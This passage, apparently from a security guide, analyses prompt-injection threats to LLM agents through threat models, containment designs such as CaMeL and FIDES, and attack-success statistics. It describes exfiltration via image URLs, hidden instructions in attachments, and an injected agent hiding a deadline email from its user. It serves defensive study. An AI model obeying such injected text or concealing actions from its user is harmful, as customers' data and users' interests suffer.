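The agent in MATRA's example is similar to the email agent but has far more power. A developer who runs an online booking service alone uses OpenClaw as an assistant. OpenClaw can run commands on the developer's computer, browse the web and send messages, and a plugin lets it read and answer support emails. It can also read a file that contains the passwords for the live customer database. Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets and nine impact scenarios, and rate eight of the scenarios as high impact.

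In one scenario, a malicious customer with little technical skill wants other customers' personal details and booking records. Anyone can write to the support address, so the customer sends an email whose attachment contains instructions in hidden comments or invisible characters. While handling the request, the agent reads the instructions, queries the database and sends the results out in a single turn.

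The attacker has two objectives: to take control of the agent's behaviour and to get the data out. There are several ways out. The agent could run curl, a common program for transferring data over the internet, or it could send an email. It could also put the data into the web address of an image in its next reply to the developer on Telegram, which loads images automatically. (EchoLeak used much the same trick.)

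| Controls | Likelihood of injection | Likelihood of getting data out | Likelihood of the loss | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, restricted recipients and cleaned links | High | Low | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox stops curl, because the agent's commands now run in a container with no network connection. But the function that sends messages and the developer's Telegram app both run outside the container. The attacker needs only one way out, so the maximum stays high and the risk stays at 9. The risk falls to 3 once the developer restricts who can receive the agent's emails and has a program remove suspicious web addresses from its replies.

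The likelihood of injection is high in every row because the agent's job is to read customer emails, so the developer can't block them. All of the improvement comes from limiting what the agent can do once an attacker has control. However, the ratings are expert judgements about an invented deployment, not results of actual attacks.

The 3 also looks optimistic. If the agent is to keep answering support emails, customers have to be on the list of permitted recipients, and the attacker is a customer. The agent could put the stolen records in its reply. The browser also runs outside the sandbox, so the agent might be able to open a web address that contains the data. Neither of the two added controls clearly blocks these paths. If either path remains open, the risk is still 9.

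### Adding an unknown method

Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, advises analysts to find such paths by looking at each point in a finished tree and asking whether there is another way it could happen. This works well for paths the analyst can think of when prompted, but the tree also needs a branch for methods nobody has thought of. A tree that Shostack reprints from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners offers a modest precedent, with branches marked "Other" beside the named kinds of fraud.

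Under every objective in the tree, the analyst adds a path called "unknown method", assumes that it succeeds, and asks what still prevents the loss. These paths make the tree an open-world threat model, meaning one that plans for attacks not on any list.

If the ratings in the last row of the table are right, an unknown method of injection that succeeds leaves the risk at 3, because the likelihood of injection was already high. But if an unknown way of getting data out succeeds, the likelihood of the loss returns to high and the risk rises to 9. The developer therefore has only one barrier against this loss, and it is hard to tell that from a score of 3.

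If the analyst assumes that unknown methods succeed at every objective at once, every high-impact scenario scores 9, and the scores can no longer be used to tell a good design from a bad one. The analyst learns more by assuming success at one objective at a time, and then at two together where one flaw could allow both. OpenAI's agents, for instance, used the same package server to exchange messages and to reach the internet.

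For the email company, the exercise might look like this if its database account can read only the sender's own record:

| Attacker's objective | Assumption | What still prevents the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Control the agent | Any email may succeed | The account cannot read other customers' records |
| Read another customer's record | The limit on the account fails | Nothing, because the agent replies to the attacker |
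| Get the record out | Any reply may carry data | The agent never had the record |

The second row shows where the company has a problem. It could add another barrier, such as a separate program that compares each outgoing reply with the sender's account. Or it could accept that a loss may happen and limit its size, for example by capping how many records the agent can read in an hour. A cap reduces the impact of a loss but doesn't change its likelihood, so it helps even if every unknown method succeeds, as long as the cap holds.

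The exercise doesn't estimate how likely an unknown method is, which is a matter for testing. It also works only for losses that are already at the top of a tree.

### STPA and losses without an attacker

MATRA covers accidents as well as attacks. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the condition "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too, and the system starts issuing refunds. The risk is 6, and falls to 3 if the agent's account can only read the database. But the analyst still chooses between attackers and accidents early on, and builds separate trees for them.

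Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, doesn't require this choice. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents often happen when every component works as designed. They describe a car rental firm in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On ferries, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived, even though nobody had attacked anything and no device had failed. Similarly, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

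STPA has four steps:

1. **State the losses and hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. The email company might write: "The system gives a customer's data to someone with no right to it." Turning this round gives a constraint: the system must not give a customer's data to anyone with no right to it.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who controls what and what feedback they get. A manager sets the agent's permissions and reads a weekly report, while the agent controls the database query and the outgoing mail.
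3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. **Ask why each unsafe action might occur.** Causes include wrong feedback, design errors and component failures.

The action "send a reply" can be unsafe in several ways. The agent might send a reply that contains another customer's record, fail to reply to a customer who has reported a stolen card, or confirm a refund before anyone has approved it. The company can write all this down without knowing who might want to cause it. Attackers enter the analysis at the fourth step, which looks for explanations. A reply might contain the wrong record because of prompt injection, because two customers have the same name, or because a note in the agent's memory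 is outdated. A constraint on what replies may contain covers all three causes.

Leveson and Thomas insist that hazards should not mention causes, and suggest listing only about seven to ten hazards. Reviewers can spot gaps in a list of ten hazards far more easily than in ATLAS.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In one example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but explains the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. To anticipate this sort of harm, Doshi and colleagues list everyone affected, including people who never use the agent, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. For example, the losses include a leak, because the user values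 privacy, and a late message, because the other people at the meeting value timely notice. Each loss then becomes a requirement that a program outside the agent could enforce. In a simplified formal model, automated checking quickly found leaks without such rules and found none once the rules were in place.

These constraints can apply to the organisation as well as the software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the constraint that safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. AISI's outdated approval of open internet access effectively broke this rule.

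According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every scenario that older methods of safety analysis found in all the comparisons, and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson created the method, and the comparisons predate today's agents. Engineers have only recently started to apply STPA to advanced AI, so there is little evidence yet on how much it finds there. The email company's best reason to use STPA is that it raises questions that a catalogue of attacks does not.

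### How the exercise fails

The worst mistake is to leave out a loss, because then there is no tree for methods discovered later. MATRA's own example may leave one out. Its table of impacts marks the accidental disclosure of database records as not applicable, although a support agent could easily paste one customer's booking into a reply to another customer, a mistake very similar to the calendar agent's.

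People also tend to treat coarse scores as measurements. The scores come from multiplying ranks, so a risk of 3 is not a third of a risk of 9, and a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance both score 3. Small changes in judgement can also double a score. Under MATRA's published tables, the customer-email example scores 3 only if the analyst judges that getting the data out takes at least moderate skill. If the analyst considered it easy, which seems reasonable once the agent is doing the work, the same controls would leave a risk of 6. The score for the cancelled bookings also depends on which rating is used. The impact table rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, which would give a risk of 4, but MATRA uses the highest rating for any source of trouble, so the accident scores 6.

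Taking the maximum across paths creates a different problem because it ignores the number of paths. An attacker who tries ten independent paths, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding on at least one, but an analyst who looks only at the best path would call the likelihood low. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend also looking at all the feasible paths together, but say this only partly solves the problem.

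They acknowledge other limits. Likelihoods rest on expert judgement, which they try to constrain by using deliberately coarse scales and recording a rating for every path. They have tried MATRA on only one agent, and it may need extensions for systems in which agents pass messages to each other. It also doesn't cover privacy-specific threats, which the email company would have to assess separately.

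Most importantly, they write that the completeness of a tree is "bounded by an analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogs consulted". In their view, the structure makes gaps easy to locate, because an analyst who learns of a new technique can see which objectives and losses it affects. It does help in this way, but only after somebody has discovered the technique. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, repeatedly and perhaps over several months, and concedes that you may always have forgotten an attack.

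A good model can also go out of date within an afternoon. Suppose the email company later lets its agent book phone calls, using a calendar tool that can send invitations to any address. Invitations can contain text, so the agent now has a new way to send data out, and the old score of 3 doesn't account for it. Doshi and colleagues note that a common standard for connecting tools to agents has made it easy to add tools that interact in ways that are hard to anticipate. Whoever connects a new tool should therefore have to redraw the data-flow diagram and rescore the trees before the agent can use it.

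## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

The email company now knows which losses it can't accept and which barriers are meant to prevent them. It can try to recognise hostile emails before the agent acts on them. It can also assume that some will take control of the agent anyway, and reduce the blast radius, the most harm a compromised system could do with its access.

### Why a limit outside the model can hold

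*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) distinguishes defences that retrain the model, those that filter or rearrange the text it reads, and those that control its actions with software outside the model. Retraining and filtering both depend on learned patterns of what an attack looks like, so an attacker can search for wording that doesn't match them.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a search against ten defences in *AutoDojo*. Their adaptive attacker was a language model that wrote an injection, was told only whether it had worked, and tried again for six rounds. A filter called PIGuard had blocked all the standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. After the search, attacks succeeded in 28.0% of test cases, each of which paired one user task with one attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the figure rose only to 4.6%, so the result depended heavily on the model behind the filter.

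Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to the text the agent was reading, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With GPT-4o-mini, attacks got past PIGuard in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had spelled out the task. An attack hidden in a to-do list can look like one more item. The email agent has this problem with every message, because its job is to do what customers ask.

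A limit outside the model, such as the restricted database account, doesn't have to recognise the attack, but it should be ordinary software rather than another language model. DRIFT, another defence in the test, restricts the agent's actions but relies on a language model for some of its judgements. The search raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

### What the guarantee covers

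Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The design rests on the principle that "the model is not a security boundary". Like the NCSC, Podala Narasimha assumes that a successful attacker controls the agent's tools. What remains is a limit on harm:

worst harm = the most harm that any sequence of permitted actions can cause

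The attack doesn't appear in this formula, which is why the limit can hold against attacks nobody has listed. The formula doesn't tell the company how likely the harm is. It also holds only under certain conditions:

- **Every action passes through the check.** One forgotten channel is enough to break the guarantee. In the example by Van hamme and colleagues, the sandbox blocked network commands but not the agent's messages.
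- **The check is correct, and the attacker can't change it or the facts it relies on.** A rule that the agent may read only the sender's record depends on knowing who the sender is. Anyone can type a false sender address, so the company's mail server has to authenticate it first.
- **The company knows what the permitted actions can do together.** Reviewing them one by one isn't enough.

### Least privilege and outbound restrictions

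Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. For example, Kubernetes' basic permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but they can't stop it from choosing zero and shutting the program down. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a rule that checks the number, just as a cap on refunds checks the amount.

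Podala Narasimha also keeps passwords out of everything the agent reads, since an agent can't leak a password it has never seen. Outbound connections are blocked by default, except to a short list of destinations that includes the model provider and a gateway program that checks each tool call.

These limits add little overhead while the agent runs but take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Outbound restrictions also don't prevent leaks through the agent's replies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent compromised by prompt injection can put sensitive data in a plausible message if it is allowed to send mail.

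### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test of whether an agent has a dangerous combination of permissions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The rule is meant to stop an attacker from using hostile text to make the agent read private data and send it out.

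The email agent has all three. If the company removed untrusted input, the agent could read only messages from trusted senders, which might suit a personal assistant but not customer service. Without private data, it could answer general questions about opening hours or delivery times. If it couldn't send email, it could draft replies for employees. Meta would also accept an agent that writes only to trusted recipients, but this agent has to reply to strangers.

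Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes or false information in a reply, and a user may confirm a dangerous action without reading it. A company applying the rule should also count saving a note as changing something, because a later session may be able to send the note's contents even if the current one can't.

### Separating the planner from the reader

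CaMeL is a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One model, the planner, sees the user's trusted request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts values such as a date or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

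This prevents an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but the attacker can still corrupt a value inside it. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's last email, an attacker who can alter that email can supply another address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and a policy allows or denies each tool call based on these tags.

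CaMeL gives strong protection, but it can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL in 629 attacked runs, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, by contrast, calls the loss "comparatively modest". The reports of large losses come from researchers with competing designs, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL's code. However, Ma and colleagues, who also have a competing design, found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though it reduced task completion the most on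 four of five models.

The design is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner must not see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation it expects. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the defended agent completed 31 (28%) at the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. The higher figure assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt, but doing so does not undo the effects of failed attempts, such as an email already sent.

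An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan this agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan included dismissing cookie notices, so it clicked on the fake one, which led to a site the attacker controlled. The researchers tried two kinds of cross-check, but attacks got past both.

Garby and colleagues found other gaps in CaMeL. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so the file's text could again control what the agent did. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off. In another case, CaMeL tracked secrets inside its interpreter but not in the surrounding program, which retried after a blocked attempt. An attacker could learn one yes-or-no fact about a secret from whether the policy had blocked the attempt,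 and could repeat this to learn a 16-digit card number in at most 54 answers.

### Information-flow control

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also tracks where data comes from, but its planner can choose each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

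Software then enforces two rules. The agent can take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, and it can send information only to people who may read it. If the planner read untrusted text directly, these rules would quickly block most actions, so FIDES stores the text in variables that the planner can pass to a tool without reading. A separate model without tools can answer questions about a variable, and the system can restrict its answer to yes or no, or to an item on a short list.

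With these rules on, no real attack succeeded in AgentDojo, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent without them. But Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks used. A company has to choose its labels without seeing the attacks, and might wrongly trust a field. The share of tasks completed without an attack, using GPT-4o, was:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
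|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct flows of confidential data, but not what an observer can infer from the order or timing of the agent's actions. FIDES also can't evaluate meaning. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, and an attacker has replaced the bill, the system must either block a legitimate kind of request or pay the attacker. Garby and colleagues found that four independent systems failed on mostly the same few cases, and regard this as a limit of the whole approach.

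Better models recover some of the task completion lost to security restrictions. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and newer models may do better still. But some tasks require a flow of data that no safe rule would allow, and a better model can't help with those. The loss can also be larger than a benchmark suggests. Progent, a defence that restricts tool calls, lowered completion by at most seven percentage points in the main AgentDojo comparison by Ma and colleagues. On the more open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), it lowered completion from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, which some of the same researchers built, still completed 43.3%, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

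The main difficulty for the email company is that CaMeL and FIDES both start from a trusted user's request, while the company's requests come from strangers. The company could write the plans itself, one for each common kind of request, and let a model without tools choose among them. With eight plans, the worst an email could do at this step is trigger the wrong one. FIDES's restricted answers work the same way, although Costa and colleagues did not test that feature.

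### Human approval

Human approval lets an agent keep permissions that would otherwise be too dangerous, but people pay less attention as requests accumulate, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. They caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

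Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. It looks like the better choice for routine work, but it is a detector, so an adaptive attacker could look for commands like the 116 it missed.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully than single commands, though some may prefer a different plan. Even so, it makes sense to ask people for approval rarely and about something they can judge. Podala Narasimha's gateway shows the approver the exact action and a preview of its effects. The approval expires and covers only that action.

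If the email company receives 3,000 messages a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each draft, checking takes 25 working hours a day. The company would need at least three full-time employees doing the sort of repetitive work that causes fatigue. It could instead require approval only for unusual requests, as long as software decides which ones are unusual.

### Caps, rate limits and reversible actions

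Caps limit the total damage when an agent misuses a permission it needs. Podala Narasimha gives each agent a budget for actions and spending, and a circuit breaker that hands the work to a person after repeated failures or refusals. These limits also help when there is no attacker, for example by stopping an agent that keeps restarting a program because it has misdiagnosed the fault.

A rate limit has to be higher than normal use. At 3,000 emails a day, the agent looks up about 125 records an hour, so the company might set the limit at 200. If the restriction on the database account failed and nobody noticed for a day, an attacker could take 4,800 records. To keep the loss to 500, the company would have to stop the agent within two and a half hours. A rate limit therefore bounds the total loss only if monitoring will stop the agent within a known time, and the company has to test that time.

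Some actions can be made reversible. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent proposes most changes for a person to review, and the system keeps a history that can be used to undo them. The email company could delay a change of address for a day and notify the old address. But it can't take back a customer record it has sent to a stranger.

### One hostile email, two designs

Suppose a customer emails a question about an order and attaches a document, worded like office correspondence, that tells the assistant to include the 50 most recent customer records for an audit. The table shows how the agent as first described would handle this email, and how a design that combines several of the limits above would.

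| Step | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | One model with all the tools reads the email | A model without tools reads it and picks "order status" from a list of eight |
| Deciding | The model accepts the request for 50 records | A program runs the fixed plan for order status |
| Looking up | The database account can read every record | The account can read only the authenticated sender's record |
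| Writing | The reply contains 50 records | A model without tools writes a reply from the sender's record |
| Sending | The reply goes to any address the model chooses | A program removes links and sends the reply to the address on file |

The unrestricted agent leaks 50 records. In the restricted design, the attack may mislead the model that reads the email just as badly, but that model can only choose the wrong plan. The model that writes the reply receives only one record, so it cannot reveal the other 49. If the attacker forges another customer's address and gets past authentication, the reply goes to that customer rather than to the attacker. An attacker who has taken over the customer's mailbox can still read the reply.

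### What remains after containment

Podala Narasimha lists the risks that remain with all the limits in place, but doesn't measure them. The first is a harmful action that the policy permits. A rule can forbid the agent from shutting down a program, but if it permits restarts, it can't block only the unwise ones. Similarly, the email agent could stay within every cap and still refund a customer who isn't owed anything.

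An injected agent can also write a misleading summary without breaking any rule, for example by passing a complaint about a stolen card to staff as a routine question. Podala Narasimha proposes careful human review, but approval fatigue makes reviewers less careful. The customer might also persuade the model to promise a large refund in its reply. Fixed templates would prevent this but make replies less useful.

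Data also leaves through the agent's connection to the model provider. Outbound restrictions must allow this connection because the agent has to send its text to the provider, including any customer records in that text. The company can send less data and rely on its contract with the provider. Foerster and colleagues suggest running the model that reads sensitive content on the company's own computers and using an outside provider only for planning.

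The enforcement layer may itself have flaws. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server that was part of their containment. Every gateway, sandbox and policy program adds software that an attacker can study, and rules spread over several of them can become inconsistent as people edit them. Podala Narasimha puts independent checks in different places, so that an attacker has to defeat more than one. The company still has to test whether those checks fail independently.

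### A narrower or a broader agent

The restricted email agent handles eight kinds of request and passes everything else to staff. The company can state its worst case. If the limits hold, a hostile email can still trigger the wrong plan and produce a false reply, but the caps limit any money lost. If the database restriction fails, the agent can expose 200 records an hour until someone stops it.

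A broader agent, with a browser, a memory and free choice among its tools, could handle many of the requests that the narrow one passes on. But nobody could say how much damage it might do, because nobody can work through every sequence of actions it could take. The company might accept that for an agent that handles only public information. If the agent had access to customer records, whoever approved it would be accepting the risk of a loss of unknown size on the customers' behalf.

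## Estimating the risk that testing has not found

The company can state a worst case for the restricted email agent, but whoever approves the agent will also want to know how often a hostile email would cause it. Developers' published scores don't answer this on their own. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's robustness score for one of its models against indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in content that a model reads. On this score, about one attack in 35 succeeded, but the score also depends on how OpenAI counted, who was attacking and how many tries they had. So if strangers sent the email agent ten attacks a day, it wouldn't follow that one would succeed every three or four days.

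### How to read an attack success rate

Testers calculate an attack success rate in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario combines a task, such as summarising an inbox, with a harmful goal, such as forwarding a contract to a stranger. Suppose testers attack an agent 200 times in each of 40 scenarios and succeed 40 times in total. The rate per attempt is 0.5%. The rate per scenario is 2.5% if all the successes came in one scenario, and 100% if each came in a different one.

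The number of tries matters just as much. If every try has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Email is free to send, so the company should assume attackers will try many times.

Some figures describe the model alone and others the model with filters around it, so the company needs the figure for the configuration it will run. Developers make that figure hard to find. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks, and only those arriving through connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI also gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic publishes attack success rates, where lower is better.

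Two tests can even rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for three versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests) gives results for the same three on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | OpenAI's tests, per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
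|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol did worst in OpenAI's tests and best in Gray Swan's, so a company choosing between the models would have made opposite choices depending on which tests it used.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and used the best to write the next batch. They automated this loop in several ways, and also held a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

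The clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks involves two defences that only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, as few as 1% succeeded. Their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful message was written as an access policy that required the agent to complete some steps before proceeding with the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help against such a message, because it presents the attacker's steps as necessary for carrying out the request.

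Testing with fixed attacks is misleading because they are usually ones that worked on earlier models. A developer can learn to block all of them without making the next attack harder to write. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take, so their 95% isn't a forecast of what an ordinary criminal would achieve. But the search by Ma and colleagues, which needed far less computing power, also got past a filter that had looked perfect against fixed attacks.

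### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

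In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

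The success rate here also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and revise the attack before asking for a verdict. They asked for only 67,634 verdicts, and 12.8% of the attacks they thought worth submitting succeeded.

For every model, late attempts succeeded about as often as early ones, so the participants had not come close to running out of successful attacks when the competition ended. Twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many successes.

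The totals could have risen in a straight line even if participants had stopped finding new kinds of attack after the first week. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for each model and scenario, so a reworded copy of a successful attack counted as another success. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, and a participant who had found one could keep using it.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and other skilled people might have found more attacks. The rates are therefore an upper bound only on what these participants could do.

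### Why successes cluster

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports rates both per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards. These are the results for Mythos 5, one of the models it compares:

| Task | Tries per scenario | Without safeguards: attempts | Without safeguards: scenarios | With safeguards: attempts | With safeguards: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
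| Coding | 200 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Take coding with safeguards. If every try had an independent 0.41% chance of success, the chance of breaking a scenario in 200 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 = 56%

so attackers should have broken about 22 of the 40 scenarios. They broke 11. The 8,000 tries produced about 33 successes, an average of three in each broken scenario and none in the other 29. With Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, the gap was wider. A rate of 2.09% per attempt would imply that attackers broke 39 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke only 15.

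So attacks succeed much more often than average in some scenarios and much less often in others. An attacker limited to a scenario where attacks rarely succeed gains little from another hundred tries, but one who can choose the scenario will succeed far more often than 0.41% of the time. The email company would need to know which kind of scenario its own agent faces. It has some reason for pessimism, because its agent takes its tasks from the emails themselves, and filters did worst in that setting.

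The coding figures have two further weaknesses. First, the automated attacker, Shade, had learned on earlier models and then attacked the newer ones in the same scenarios, but it had not adapted to Mythos 5 itself. Second, the counts are small. Safeguards seem to have increased the number of broken scenarios from eight to 11 while slightly reducing the number of successes, so they probably made little measurable difference to Mythos 5 in this test.

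When Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic reported that it had achieved the best result so far on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In the browser test, attackers still succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and broke more than half of the scenarios when the model had no safeguards, but they broke none when safeguards were in place.

### What zero out of 129 means

A test without a single success still leaves room for a failure rate above zero, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much. Suppose attackers can break a share p of all scenarios, and the testers pick n scenarios at random. The chance that they find no breakable scenario is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

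(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For the browser test, 3/129 is about 2.3%, so with 95% confidence, attackers with ten tries could break at most one scenario in 43.

The rule requires independent trials, and the coding results show that attempts within one scenario are not independent. The number of scenarios is therefore a safer choice than the 1,290 attempts, which would lower the bound to 0.23% per attempt.

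Later tests can also find a successful attack where earlier ones found none. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 reported no successful attacks in 129 browser environments when the model ran with safeguards and without extended thinking (lengthy reasoning before acting). In the June card, after Anthropic had updated the safeguards, attackers succeeded in one of the 129 environments in the same mode. Both results are compatible with a true rate of 1%, so the difference may be due to chance, but the second result showed within five weeks that the first should not have been read as proof that no attack could succeed.

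The bound also applies only to the model and safeguards together. If an attacker gets past the safeguards on Mythos 5, or a company forgets to switch them on, 71 of the 129 scenarios are open to attack. For Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, the number is nine. Both models scored zero with safeguards, but a company using Mythos 5 depends almost entirely on them, while Sonnet 5 would still resist most of the attacks without them.

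### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

The Decoder based its suggestion that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem on this same test, run a month later. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder notes that this holds only with auto mode switched on. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 scenarios, or 15 when the model ran without extended thinking, far fewer than the 81 and 60 they had broken with Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had done better still without safeguards, and both it and Mythos 5 had already scored zero with them.

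Attacks still worked outside the browser. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect incoming content for injected instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the other tests, Anthropic switched on only the probes. Attackers broke four of 40 coding scenarios and one of 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 tries each. On Gray Swan's benchmark, without safeguards, attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding with one try and a 2.0% chance within 15. The benchmark is a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that had worked on several other models, so we can learn little from its rates about an attacker who adapts to Opus 5.

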